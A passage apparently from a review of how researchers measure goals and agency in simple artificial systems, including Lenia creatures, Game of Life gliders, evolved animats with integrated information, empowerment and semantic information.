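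Nobody can repeat this exhaustive test for much larger surroundings. Adding a second ring of cells brings the number of arrangements to 2⁵⁶, about 72 million billion, so Beer only sampled the two-ring cases. A third ring brings the number to 2⁹⁶. In Lenia, where each cell can take any value between 0 and 1, even the nearest surroundings have too many states to list. Researchers there have sampled a few kinds of disturbance, using obstacles and hidden regions. Cool and colleagues use the term "cognitive basin" for the part of a creature's basin of attraction that one kind of disturbance can reach.

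Sometimes mathematics can replace enumeration. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul described the glider as a closed network of 352 local processes and derived its limits of survival from how those processes depend on one another. This gave exact counts for two rings. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements have a glider in the centre, and the glider lasts another step in about 0.13% of them. The method requires a complete description of the pattern's organisation, which nobody has for Orbium.

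A high survival rate does not show that a pattern does anything to survive. The block, a motionless two-by-two square, has 20 cells surrounding it and its border of "off" cells. Working through the rule shows that the block survives 15,125 of the 2²⁰ possible arrangements of those cells, or 1.4%. That is more than three times the wedge's rate, even though the wedge moves and changes course.

In a related objection, Di Paolo argues that Maturana and Varela's framework distinguishes survival from disintegration but not better from worse, while a living thing also regulates itself in relation to the limits of its survival. Beer replies that the disturbances a glider survives leave it in different states, which affect what it can survive next. Its wedge shape, for example, tolerates over three times as many disturbances as its rocket shape. Some states are therefore safer than others, but an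 undisturbed glider alternates between the two shapes whatever lies ahead of it, so it does not seek out the safer one.

### Goals as attractors

Heylighen proposes defining a goal as an attractor, which gives a general account of what such tests measure. The classical marks of goal-directedness follow from this definition, because a system returns to its attractor from anywhere in the basin, by whatever route, and after any disturbance that leaves it inside. The definition does not require conscious intention or a future state that acts on the present. Heylighen suggests that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that these may model the first goal-directed systems.

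The AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed a similar definition of optimisation in a 2020 essay, *The Ground of Optimization*. In Flint's account, an optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting ones, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to the whole system, without first dividing it into an agent and an environment. Flint accepts that it includes a ball rolling into a valley.

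Heylighen excludes such cases by counting only attractors far from equilibrium. *Goal-directedness*, an earlier Principia Cybernetica Web entry he wrote with Joslyn, explains that a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed one must actively maintain a state that would not otherwise last. For example, a room with a thermostat stays warm in winter only while the heating works.

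Nagel tried another way to avoid classifying a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed. He required that the system's own structure produce the correction. A Watt governor, for example, stops regulating a steam engine's speed if someone disconnects it. Bedau answers that the marble also stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl.

Heylighen's restriction works better, but it still includes a candle flame, which burns fuel to keep its shape. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the norms behind it have different origins. They therefore conclude that returning to an attractor is not sufficient for agency. In their view, a system must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen.

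Cool and colleagues reasonably object that the restriction also excludes Lenia creatures. Unlike the ball, Orbium is not at rest, and it is more like the flame, but it has no fuel to measure.

If researchers drop the restriction, they need another way to exclude the empty grid, which is also an attractor. In Orbium's world, empty cells stay empty, faint activity fades away, and a creature that evaporates leaves nothing behind. Without the restriction, the definition would imply that a dying Orbium is pursuing emptiness as its goal. Bedau describes the general problem that if every equilibrium counted as a goal, a malfunctioning system would be directed towards the wrong one.

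Cool and colleagues suggest grading systems by the structure of their attractors and basins, such as how many ways a creature can vary while remaining the same creature, and how disturbances push it along those variations. This might distinguish Orbium from both the ball and the empty grid, but they have not yet given a formula for it.

A system can also recover from damage without having been selected or trained to do so. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* examines growing neural cellular automata, in which every cell runs the same small neural network, trained to produce a target pattern, and notes that these systems tolerate some damage even if they were never damaged in training. A likely explanation is that learning to maintain a pattern creates an attractor with a basin around it, and training with damage then widens the basin. Seeing the pattern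 return also reveals little about how its parts restore it.

### Progress and detours

Survival tests record whether a system recovers from a disturbance, while Lee and McShea's persistence and plasticity measures also describe how it recovers. A system can score high on one of these measures and low on the other. An agent that zigzags towards a goal, getting slightly closer with almost every step, has high persistence but low plasticity because its path is so long. An agent that mostly drifts but occasionally dashes straight for the goal may have low persistence and high plasticity.

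Persistence depends on R, the share of moves that would bring the entity closer to its goal by chance, and the layout of the world affects R. On a square grid, an entity that moves up, down, left or right usually has two helpful moves out of four, so R is 0.5. When it is on the same row as the goal, only one move in four helps, so R is 0.25. If half of an entity's moves bring it closer, its persistence is 0 in most places but (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33 on that row. In a corner where every possible move helps, R is 1 and persistence is undefined. Bacteria at the edge of a dish also tend to move towards food in the centre whether or not the food attracts them, because the edge limits where they can go.

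These measures are harder to apply to Orbium. Lee and McShea designed them for goals outside the entity, though they allow for movement through abstract spaces, such as a change in the temperature of a house. One could count the time steps that bring a disturbed Orbium closer to its standard form. But Lenia is deterministic, and it is unclear what a randomly behaving Orbium would do, so there is no natural value for R.

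Persistence also counts every move away from the goal as a failure, although getting round an obstacle often requires one. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used a measure that gives credit for such detours. They took three textbook sorting algorithms and replaced the central procedure with a rule that runs separately for each number in the list. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger. They also made some numbers "frozen". Some of these never start a swap but can be moved by others, and the rest do not move at all.

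The decentralised versions sorted more reliably than the traditional ones when some numbers were faulty. In tests on lists of 100 numbers, decentralised bubble sort and insertion sort needed about as many swaps as the originals. Zhang and colleagues also found that lists sometimes became less sorted on the way round a defect, which nobody had programmed them to do. They call this "delayed gratification" and measure it by comparing a fall in sortedness with the rise that follows:

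D = (rise − fall) / fall

Sortedness is the percentage of numbers larger than the one before them, with the first number always counted as in order. If sortedness falls 4 points from 60% to 56% and then rises 10 points to 66%, D is (10 − 4) / 4 = 1.5.

A positive D is weak evidence of getting round an obstacle, because it can occur when there is no obstacle. Ordinary bubble sort, with nothing frozen, sorts the list 3 4 1 2 as follows:

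| List after each swap | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 (start) | 75% | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 1 2 4 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then climbs by 50, which gives a D of 1 if the whole climb counts. But every swap corrects one pair, so the list makes steady progress without a detour when measured by the last column. The dip in sortedness comes from the choice of measure. The change in D as more numbers are frozen is more informative, though even an increase might arise because the frozen numbers disrupt the order of the swaps.

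In the decentralised bubble and insertion sorts, numbers can swap only with adjacent numbers, so none can get past a defective number that cannot move. The defective number splits the list into two parts, and at best each part ends up sorted separately.

The reliability result is more convincing than the detours because it is based on how well the lists end up sorted. It shows that a local rule can cope with faults that nobody programmed it to handle. The goal was designed, since people wrote all three algorithms to sort numbers.

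### What must be fixed before comparing scores

Recovery scores are comparable only if the researchers have used the same disturbances, allowed the same time and applied the same test of identity.

Which of two patterns scores as more robust can depend on the mix of disturbances in the test. Suppose one pattern survives 90% of small disturbances and 30% of large ones, while another survives 60% of both. If 20% of the disturbances are large, the first pattern scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and beats the second, which scores 0.60. If 80% are large, the first pattern scores 0.42 and loses. Rankings also reversed in the robustness tests in Lenia, where the creatures found by hand did worst against moving obstacles and best under heavy noise.

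No mix of disturbances is correct in general, although one may suit a particular environment. Publishing a separate survival rate for each kind and size of disturbance lets readers apply their own weights. Timing also matters. A glider in the Game of Life alternates between two shapes, the wedge and the rocket, and some arrangements of surrounding cells that only redirect a wedge destroy a rocket.

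Allowing more time for recovery can lower or raise a score. For the wedge, the survival rate drops from 0.43% after one step to about 0.013% after more than ten. But a severely distorted Lenia creature may need many steps to regain its form, so it would be scored as lost in a short test.

The experimenter usually chooses the test of identity, such as the mass below which Cool and colleagues count a creature as dead. Beer and colleagues derived the glider's limits from its own organisation, but the researcher still has to decide which changes matter. Beer counts a glider as the same whichever way it travels. If it also had to keep its direction, the number of disturbances that the wedge survives for one step would drop from 72,440 to 29,432.

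Researchers must also decide whether a pattern that disappears for a while and then returns has recovered. Game of Life enthusiasts can redirect gliders, but in every case Beer examined, their method destroys the original glider and creates another several steps later, so Beer does not count it as survival. K4s, the Lenia creature that sometimes collapses into a pulsating shape, counts as recovered under Cool and colleagues' test once it regains its usual form, but by Beer's standard it would probably count as a new creature.

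## Representation and integrated information in evolved neural agents

Recovery tests use only a system's outward behaviour. Researchers have also tried to measure what happens inside an agent, using animats whose controllers are small enough to analyse completely.

### The block-catching world

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) uses a grid world 16 cells wide and 36 high, with its left and right edges joined. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one cell down and one cell sideways at each step. An animat three cells wide moves left and right along the bottom. Its task is to catch blocks of some sizes, by being underneath when they land, and avoid the others. Its two sensors have a one-cell blind spot between them, and each switches on when a block is directly above it at any height.

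A single sensor reading can sometimes distinguish a three-cell block from a one-cell block, because only the three-cell block can trigger both sensors at once. No single reading shows which way a block is moving, so the animat has to combine readings from at least two steps.

The controller is a Markov Brain, a network of elements that are either on or off. Each element's next state is set by a logical rule, such as "turn on if the left sensor is on and element B is off". In these experiments the network has two sensors, up to four hidden elements and two motors. A genome encodes the wiring and the rules, which stay fixed during an animat's life but evolve over generations, starting from one with no connections.

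The experimenters set the goal in this world by scoring each animat on the share of 128 trials in which it responds correctly to the block. Animats with higher scores leave more offspring. Because the objective is designed, unlike the energy budgets under which some other animats evolve, the experiments provide little evidence about whether goals can arise unprompted. But the experimenters know the task for certain, so these animats are useful for testing measures of what goes on inside an agent.

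### Representation

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, wanted to measure how much an animat's internal states reveal about the world beyond what its sensors show at that moment. They called this representation:

R = H(E:M|S)

Here E is the state of the environment, M is the state of the hidden elements and motors, and S is the state of the sensors. The colon stands for shared information, so R is the mutual information between E and M for someone who already knows S. It can also be written as a difference:

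R = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the sensors show only that something is overhead, leaving one bit of uncertainty about the direction. If a hidden element is on exactly when the block is moving right, learning its state removes that uncertainty and R is 1 bit. In a camera that only stores what its chip detects, the internal state adds nothing to the sensor reading. The two terms are therefore equal and R is 0, however detailed the picture is.

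Marstaller and colleagues use the camera to show that R excludes mere copying. But a camera that also stored the previous frame would score above zero, because two successive frames show which way a block is moving. A positive R can therefore come from simple storage or from something more sophisticated.

The animats had four sensors and ten hidden elements, and had to catch two-cell blocks and avoid four-cell blocks. Four yes-or-no facts described the environment: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving. The sensor readings already determined the first, so at most three bits could count towards R.

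Over 10,000 generations, average R rose along with the average score. Among the final animats from 200 populations, those with higher R tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.55). But R reached only about 0.6 bits, as Albantakis (2017) points out in *A Tale of Two Animats*, so the animats seem to have needed little information about these facts beyond what their sensors supplied. When Marstaller and colleagues evolved more conventional neural networks on the same task, R again rose over the generations, but it did not predict which of the final networks did well. The best of these networks handled 77 of the 80 test cases.

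R also measures correlation rather than use, so it would count a hidden element that tracked the block's direction perfectly but sent its signal nowhere. Marstaller and colleagues offer indirect evidence that their animats did use their internal states. As the Markov Brains evolved, their movements became harder to predict from the preceding sensor reading alone, so something inside must have been guiding them. It need not have been the information about size and direction that R detects. Testing this would require changing the relevant elements and seeing whether the animat moves differently. The same problem affects probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activity.

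Even if the animat uses the information, R does not show what its goal is. An animat that caught the large blocks and avoided the small ones would need the same information about size and could have the same R. The experimenters also choose which facts to look for, and Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their choice reflects what they believed was important.

### Integrated information

Integrated information, Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness. It depends only on how a network's elements affect one another, whatever their states happen to correlate with outside. For a network in a given state, the calculation goes as follows:

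1. **Cause information:** take an element in its current state, and work out which states of the network one step earlier could have produced it. Compare this with a starting point at which every earlier state is equally likely.
2. **Effect information:** work out in the same way how far the element's current state narrows down the network's next state.
3. **Groups:** do this for every group of elements too, but count a group only if it constrains the past and the future in ways that its members do not when taken separately.
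4. **Partition:** divide the network into two parts, replace the signals from one part to the other with random noise, and measure how much the results of the earlier steps change.
5. **Minimum loss:** repeat this for every possible cut. Φ is the loss from the least damaging one.

As an example of the first step, an element might turn on only if both of its inputs were on. Finding it on leaves one of four possible input states, which gives 2 bits of cause information if one measures the difference in bits. Finding it off rules out only one of the four states and gives about 0.42 bits.

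Two hidden elements, A and B, illustrate the cut. If each copies the other's last state, cutting either connection with noise destroys information, so Φ is above zero. If B copies A but A copies a sensor, no signals run from B to A, so cutting that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero if A and B each copy only their own last state, because neither affects the other, even though both have a memory.

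Any network in which signals pass between elements in only one direction has a Φ of zero. The sensors of these animats receive no input from other elements, and the motors send no output to them, so neither can belong to an integrated group. Researchers therefore calculate Φ for each set of hidden elements and look for the set with the highest value. In integrated information theory, that set counts as a single entity with its own causal borders.

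### Two animats with perfect scores

The simplest task was to catch blocks of one cell and avoid blocks of three. Albantakis and colleagues evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced animats with perfect scores. Six of the 13 had feedback between their hidden elements and a Φ above zero, while the other seven had a Φ of zero.

Albantakis compares an integrated animat with one that is not integrated. Both have only two hidden elements and make no mistakes, so their scores don't distinguish them.

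The animat with zero Φ has a memory, although her essay describes it as purely feedforward. In the original experiment, each of its hidden elements feeds back to itself, which lets it store an earlier reading. There are no feedback loops between different hidden elements.

Lineages could gain or lose integration on the way to a perfect score. One had an integrated network early on, then lost it around generation 13,800, and its score jumped. Another had a Φ of zero for most of its history, and its score rose from 87.5% to 100% just after an integrated group formed.

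Animats could achieve a perfect score on this task with different movements, and the integrated solutions were more varied. Among all the animats that ever scored perfectly, Albantakis and colleagues counted 332 patterns of behaviour in those with integrated networks and 44 in the rest.

### Harder tasks and a maze

Albantakis and colleagues also evolved animats on tasks that require more memory, with 50 populations for each.

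| Task | Most successful lineages | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Catch size 1, avoid size 3 | 13 with perfect scores | 6 of 13 |
| Catch size 1, avoid size 2 | 22 with perfect scores | 16 of 22 |
| Catch sizes 3 and 6, avoid 4 and 5 | 8 with scores above 90% | 8 of 8 |
| Catch size 1, avoid size 3, using one sensor | 4 with scores of 98.4% | 3 of 4 |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, but average Φ across all 50 lineages was also higher in the second task than in the first, and higher still in the third. The task in the last row uses the same blocks as the first but takes away a sensor. This forces the animat to remember more, and average Φ rose.

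*Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015) explains that an integrated network can have more mechanisms with the same number of elements, which matters when there are only four hidden elements. With unlimited elements and time, a network with zero Φ could solve any of these tasks. The results therefore show that integration lets a network build a memory from fewer elements, but not that pursuing an outcome requires integration.

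Φ was much more closely linked to success in a maze experiment. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) scored animats on how far they got through a series of walls, each with one door. A beacon in each doorway showed whether the next door lay to the right, but the animat could read it only while in the doorway, so it had to remember the reading. They evolved 64 populations for about 50,000 generations, tested one animat from late in each run on ten new mazes, and compared its score with several measures, including Φ.

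| Measure | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Φ of the most integrated set of elements | 0.94 |
| Loss when the network is cut into single elements | 0.78 |
| Statistical dependence among the elements at one moment | 0.78 |
| Information that sensors carry about the next movement | 0.63 |
| Information carried forward by the whole network beyond that carried by single elements | 0.55 |
| All information carried forward by the network | 0.34 |

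It makes sense that the sensor measure does worse than Φ in a task that needs memory, since an animat that acts on a remembered beacon is not reacting to its latest reading. But much of the 0.94 is probably due to a single ability. The runs fell into two groups, scoring above 70% or below about 60%, and the groups differed almost entirely in whether the animat used the beacon. This is also an earlier version of Φ, based on the states that animats passed through in the maze instead of all possible states. The block-catching experiments used the later version and followed each lineage through time. In those experiments, the average correlation between Φ and score was only 0.11 on the easiest task and 0.50 on the hardest.

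Calculating Φ also takes a great deal of computation. Edlund and colleagues searched every way of dividing a network into any number of parts. A network of ten elements can be divided in 115,975 ways, and a network of 16 in about 10 billion. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, the number of possible divisions has 458 digits.

### What a system is and what it does

Albantakis concludes from her two animats that whether goals are meaningful for a system depends on what the system is rather than what it does. In her view, correlations such as R are meaningful to the investigator, who picked out the facts, but not necessarily to the animat. For a goal to matter to the animat itself, it must exist in the way the animat's elements constrain one another, and there must be a single entity for it to matter to. The animat with zero Φ fails the second requirement because any border around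 a set of its elements would be arbitrary. The other contains a tiny entity with borders of its own.

She does not claim that the integrated animat has goals. Its two hidden elements provide at most three mechanisms (each element alone and the pair), which might be enough for a distinction such as "same" or "different". The animat would need an enormous number of mechanisms to have goals of its own, and she leaves open what kind of structure those goals would require.

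Both animats succeed from every starting position in the test, so judged by behaviour alone they are equally goal-directed. Φ is more relevant to individuality, the first of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, than to goal-directedness.

Even an entity's causal border depends on the level of description. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) took the best animat from the hardest task and rebuilt its network out of 72 simple logic gates, grouped into units that do the job of the original elements. The rebuilt animat behaves exactly like the original, but Φ is higher for the units than for the gates. The theory's rule is to use whichever level gives the highest Φ.

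A more basic objection is that no behavioural experiment could support a claim of this kind. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, direct it at theories that identify consciousness with causal structure. Replacing a network's feedback loops with extra layers "unfolds" it into a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A person with an unfolded brain would say and do the same things, but Φ would drop to zero, and integrated information theory would imply that the person was no longer conscious. Researchers learn about consciousness from what people say and do, so they could not confirm this. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

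Their argument is about consciousness, but it also applies to goals. An unfolded copy of the integrated animat would catch and avoid the same blocks, so no arrangement of blocks could show that it lacked something the original had. Damaging the two networks internally might affect them differently, but that would only show that they are wired differently, which the experimenters already know.

One reply is that behaviour is not the only evidence, because experimenters can also measure brain activity. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* proposes to validate the theory on human brains first and then apply it to other systems, even where their behaviour suggests a different answer. Another reply, from Kleiner and Hoel (2020) in *Falsification and consciousness*, is that the problem is not specific to Φ but affects almost every current theory of consciousness, because researchers infer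 experience from reports that are independent of the data the theories use to predict it. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, disagrees, arguing that a broad class of theories based on function escapes this problem. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that if experience can change while every report stays the same, then reports about experience cannot be trusted, including those on which integrated information theory bases its starting assumptions.

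The first reply is of little help with animats, whoever is right about consciousness. Researchers can compare people's reports of their experiences with brain activity, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether an animat's goal matters to it. Albantakis's claim is therefore best read as a proposal about what "having a goal" should mean. Φ can still be a reasonable measure of integration if one rejects the proposal, and Herzog and colleagues allow that integrated information theory may be a good theory of something other than consciousness.

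### Comparing measures of autonomy

Φ is one of many proposed measures of autonomy, and they do not all identify the same agents as autonomous. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, evolved Markov Brains to follow paths marked with signs for left and right turns. The signs had fixed meanings in one condition, but in the other two their meanings changed at random from trial to trial, much as in the Avida experiments on learning. She then compared the 97 agents, out of 150 runs, that completed every path.

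One of the measures is the influence that an agent's own state has on its next state, over and above the influence of recent sensor readings:

A = H(next state | last m readings) − H(next state | last m readings and current state)

These agents are deterministic, so the second term is zero and A is the uncertainty left after seeing only the readings. With four readings, A was close to 0 bits when the signs had fixed meanings and about 1 bit when they did not. The extra bit is probably the agent's memory of which sign means left.

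A was nearly the same for all agents in a given condition, so it seems to reflect the task more than the agent. The causal version of A, which uses every possible state, not just those that occurred on the paths, varied widely among agents that solved the same task. Φ also varied, and was zero for agents without feedback between hidden elements. Such agents evolved in all three conditions.

Whether the extra bit counts as autonomy is debatable, since the agent got it from the environment. It might disappear if the measure took more past readings into account. An agent that acts on what it learned twenty steps ago still depends on its history, even though it is independent of its immediate surroundings. Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, because with a long enough history the measure might pick up only random noise in the agent's elements.

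### The causes of a single action

Another measure in the comparison, the share of an action's immediate causes that lies in the hidden elements, did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. It builds on a method that Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, used to trace what made a block-catching animat move. In the simplest case, the strength of a cause is

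α = log₂( p(cause | action) / p(cause) )

where the probabilities come from considering all possible earlier states. A strength of 1 bit means that the action makes the earlier state twice as likely as it would otherwise be. The method also handles causes of two motor states taken together, which count only if they add something to the causes of each motor state alone.

In one example, an animat moves right at step 15. The right sensor and a hidden element, D, cause the left motor to be off, with a causal strength of about 1.4 bits. The right sensor and two other hidden elements cause the right motor to be on, with a causal strength of about 0.4 bits. The left sensor has connections to both motors but contributes nothing. At step 32 the animat moves right again, and this time the left sensor is among the causes. So the same movement by the same animat can have different causes, which neither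 the wiring diagram nor the movement would reveal.

Juel and colleagues then traced those causes back to their own causes, for up to 15 steps or until only sensors were left. They compared animats from the simplest task with animats that had a single sensor and with animats that had to tell four block sizes apart. The chains of causes were longer and stronger in both harder conditions. Hidden elements caused a larger share of actions only in the animats with one sensor. That result comes mainly from the 11 of 50 populations that scored at least 80% with one sensor, whereas nearly all populations reached that score in the other conditions.

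This method comes closer than Φ to testing Barandiaran and colleagues' second condition, that the system itself should do the adjusting. But a cause inside the animat need not be a goal, since it could be just a stored sensor reading. Juel and colleagues also leave open whether the cause of a cause is always a cause of the action. The answer affects whether an action can be called self-caused, because in an animat without randomness, the wiring, starting state and earlier sensor readings determine the states of the hidden elements.

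## Empowerment and semantic information

Juel and colleagues traced an animat's movements back to their causes. Empowerment looks the other way, from an agent's actions to what the agent can sense afterwards. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a general guide for choosing between situations when an agent has no particular task. It is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into its later sensor readings:

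E = max I(A;S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading that follows the last one. The maximum is over all probability distributions of A. This maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensor readings.

### Counting an agent's options

If every action has a fixed result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent on a grid senses its own position and can either move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. In the open, it can reach five cells in one step, counting its own, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves fail and leave the agent where it was, just as staying put does. Three outcomes remain, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. At the end of a corridor, there are only two outcomes, so empowerment is 1 bit. Over two steps in the open, the agent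 can reach 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits.

Counting outcomes is not enough to calculate empowerment when there is noise. An agent that can go left or right but senses the wrong result one time in ten has an empowerment of 0.53 bits, the same as the information in the unreliable lamp.

Empowerment counts only the influence that an agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps. Far from the box, it is 5.93 bits. Near a box that cannot move, it drops to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some paths. Near a box that the agent can push, it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. But if the agent can't sense where the box is, a pushable box doesn't change its empowerment.

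### Agents that maximise empowerment

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated a pole hinged to a moving cart. At each step, a program pushed the cart left or right, choosing whichever push led to the state with more empowerment over the next ten steps. The program balanced the pole without being instructed to. Once the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the cart does and empowerment is zero, whereas an upright pole can still end up at many different angles.

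The researchers influenced this result by calculating the agent's empowerment with the pole's angle as its only sensor input. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting what the agent seeks to control. Whoever chooses the sensor can therefore determine part of what looks like the agent's goal.

Klyubin and colleagues also evolved sensors, scoring each by how much empowerment it gave an agent near a signal source. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters that captured roughly where the source was. At 12 cells or more, they were arcs that captured only its direction.

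*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reviews further simulations, including one in which agents that could sense local crowding evolved to maximise their own empowerment and arranged themselves into structures. Agents have the most empowerment at an intermediate distance from one another, because an isolated agent has nothing to sense and a hemmed-in agent cannot move. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, agents that maximised empowerment avoided colliding with others whose behaviour they could not predict, because interacting with them made the results of their own actions less certain.

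Researchers set maximising empowerment as an objective in all these simulations. The results show that a single general score can produce a range of sensible behaviour. They don't show that evolution has led real organisms to act as if they maximise empowerment, which Salge and colleagues call a hypothesis that nobody has yet conclusively supported.

### Options and goals

Empowerment is very weak evidence of whether an agent has a goal, because it ignores what the agent does. Klyubin and colleagues compare calculating it to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The formula in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) has no variable for a goal, and it uses the choice of actions that gives the maximum only to score a state. An animat heading for food therefore has the same empowerment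 as one moving at random, if they have the same body and are in the same cell.

Averaging over an agent's whole path does not solve this. On an empty 10-by-10 grid, an agent that picks among the five actions at random spends equal time in every cell in the long run, and its one-step empowerment averages 2.19 bits. An agent that goes straight to food in a corner and stays there ends up at 1.58 bits. The food-seeker scores lower because it has reached its goal. For the same reason, as Salge and colleagues point out, an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal that leaves it with few options.

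Empowerment is more relevant to Barandiaran and colleagues' second condition for agency, that the system itself adjusts how it and its environment interact. An agent with no empowerment cannot change what it senses. But an agent that can make adjustments may not make them, or may not make them for any particular purpose.

### The scrambling test

Semantic information depends on what the system does with its information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define it as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to go on existing. The basic test compares two sets of runs:

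1. Start many copies of the system in their usual environments, let them run for a chosen time, and measure their viability, meaning how well they have continued to exist.
2. Start again with the same mix of systems and environments, but pair them at random, so that a system's state no longer carries any information about its surroundings.
3. Let these run for the same time, measure viability again, and subtract it from the first result.

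Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. Moving rocks to different fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year. Swapping hurricanes between equally warm seas barely changes their chance of lasting another hour. But birds that remember where they stored food are more likely to die if they wake up in a different forest. The test therefore distinguishes the birds from the hurricanes, whereas Heylighen's definition of a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium does not.

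Losing all the information may reduce viability even if only a little of it matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system with one bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things irrelevant to its survival. To find the meaningful part, they consider partial scramblings, which remove some distinctions between environments and keep others. They look for the one that removes the most information while leaving viability unchanged. The information that remains is the semantic information.

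Their worked example has an agent in the middle of a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts out knowing where the food is, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat food in its own location or the next one, so food in any of the three middle locations is already within reach. Scrambling the differences among those three does no harm, but the agent still needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle:

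0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.6 log₂ (5/3) = 1.37 bits

The other 0.95 bits make no difference to survival. R, the measure of representation, would count all 2.32 bits whether or not they affected anything, as long as the agent's sensors did not show the food.

Information can also be harmful. In a variation, the agent moves away from the food, so scrambling its information helps it survive. Semantic information includes the bits that affect viability in either direction, so a large amount does not show that a system uses its information well. Judging that also requires knowing how the information changes viability.

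This version covers information that the system has at the start. A second version covers information that the system acquires over time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it with transfer entropy, which is the information that the environment's current state adds about the system's next state once the system's current state is known.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the second version to a simulated forager that moves at constant speed, burns fuel and dies when its tank is empty. When food comes within 4 units, the forager turns towards it and keeps going in that direction until it collects something. It can collect any item within 1 unit, and each one refills a tenth of the tank.

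The researchers added noise to the direction in which the forager turns. At noise level η, the error is equally likely to be anything up to 180η degrees on either side, so 0 means a perfect turn and 1 means a completely random one. Each detection then carries log₂(1/η) bits of information. They measured viability as the average lifetime over 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

As noise increases from zero, viability at first stays almost level and then falls steeply. The turning point follows from the geometry:

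η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

With a collecting distance r of 1 and a sensing distance R of 4, a forager always passes close enough to collect its target if its heading is off by no more than 14.5 degrees either way, and sometimes misses if the error can be larger. That range is about 0.08 of a full circle, so the threshold is log₂(1/0.08), or about 3.6 bits per detection. An extra bit raises viability most near this threshold.

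Runs on the level part of the curve lasted about 750 time steps on average, roughly 15 times as long as a full tank lasts without food. According to a formula Sowinski and colleagues derived, a forager that turns completely at random in their main simulations would survive only about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts. Those simulations all began with half a tank, so even this forager survives longer by running into food.

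The threshold was the same at different speeds and for four ways of searching, including moving in straight lines and wandering at random. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the angle at which the forager starts to miss can be calculated without information theory. The forager is still a useful check on the measure, because its designers made it turn towards food and the test correctly shows that its survival depends on this.

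The 3.6 bits do not quite fit Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, though. Even a small error makes the forager travel slightly further to its food, so the curve is never perfectly level. If viability had to stay exactly the same, no noise would be acceptable and the amount of semantic information would be infinite. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), a study of simulated cells that follow chemical gradients, avoids this problem by allowing a small, stated loss of viability. Cells that took in more information were more viable in difficult conditions, but information beyond a certain amount hardly helped in easier ones. The amount of semantic information therefore depends on the environment as well as the cell.

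Wagner and colleagues ran a similar test in Avida, blinding prey to food and measuring the effect on fitness instead of survival. Other researchers have applied the framework beyond foraging. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) uses it on a model of a planet, and *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses experiments with flow reactors and synthetic cells.

### Choices behind the scores

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest defining autonomous agency by semantic information, so that a system with more semantic information counts as more of an agent. But semantic information, like empowerment, depends on choices that someone has to make first.

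| Choice | Empowerment | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What counts as an action and what as a sensor reading | What belongs to the system and what to the environment |
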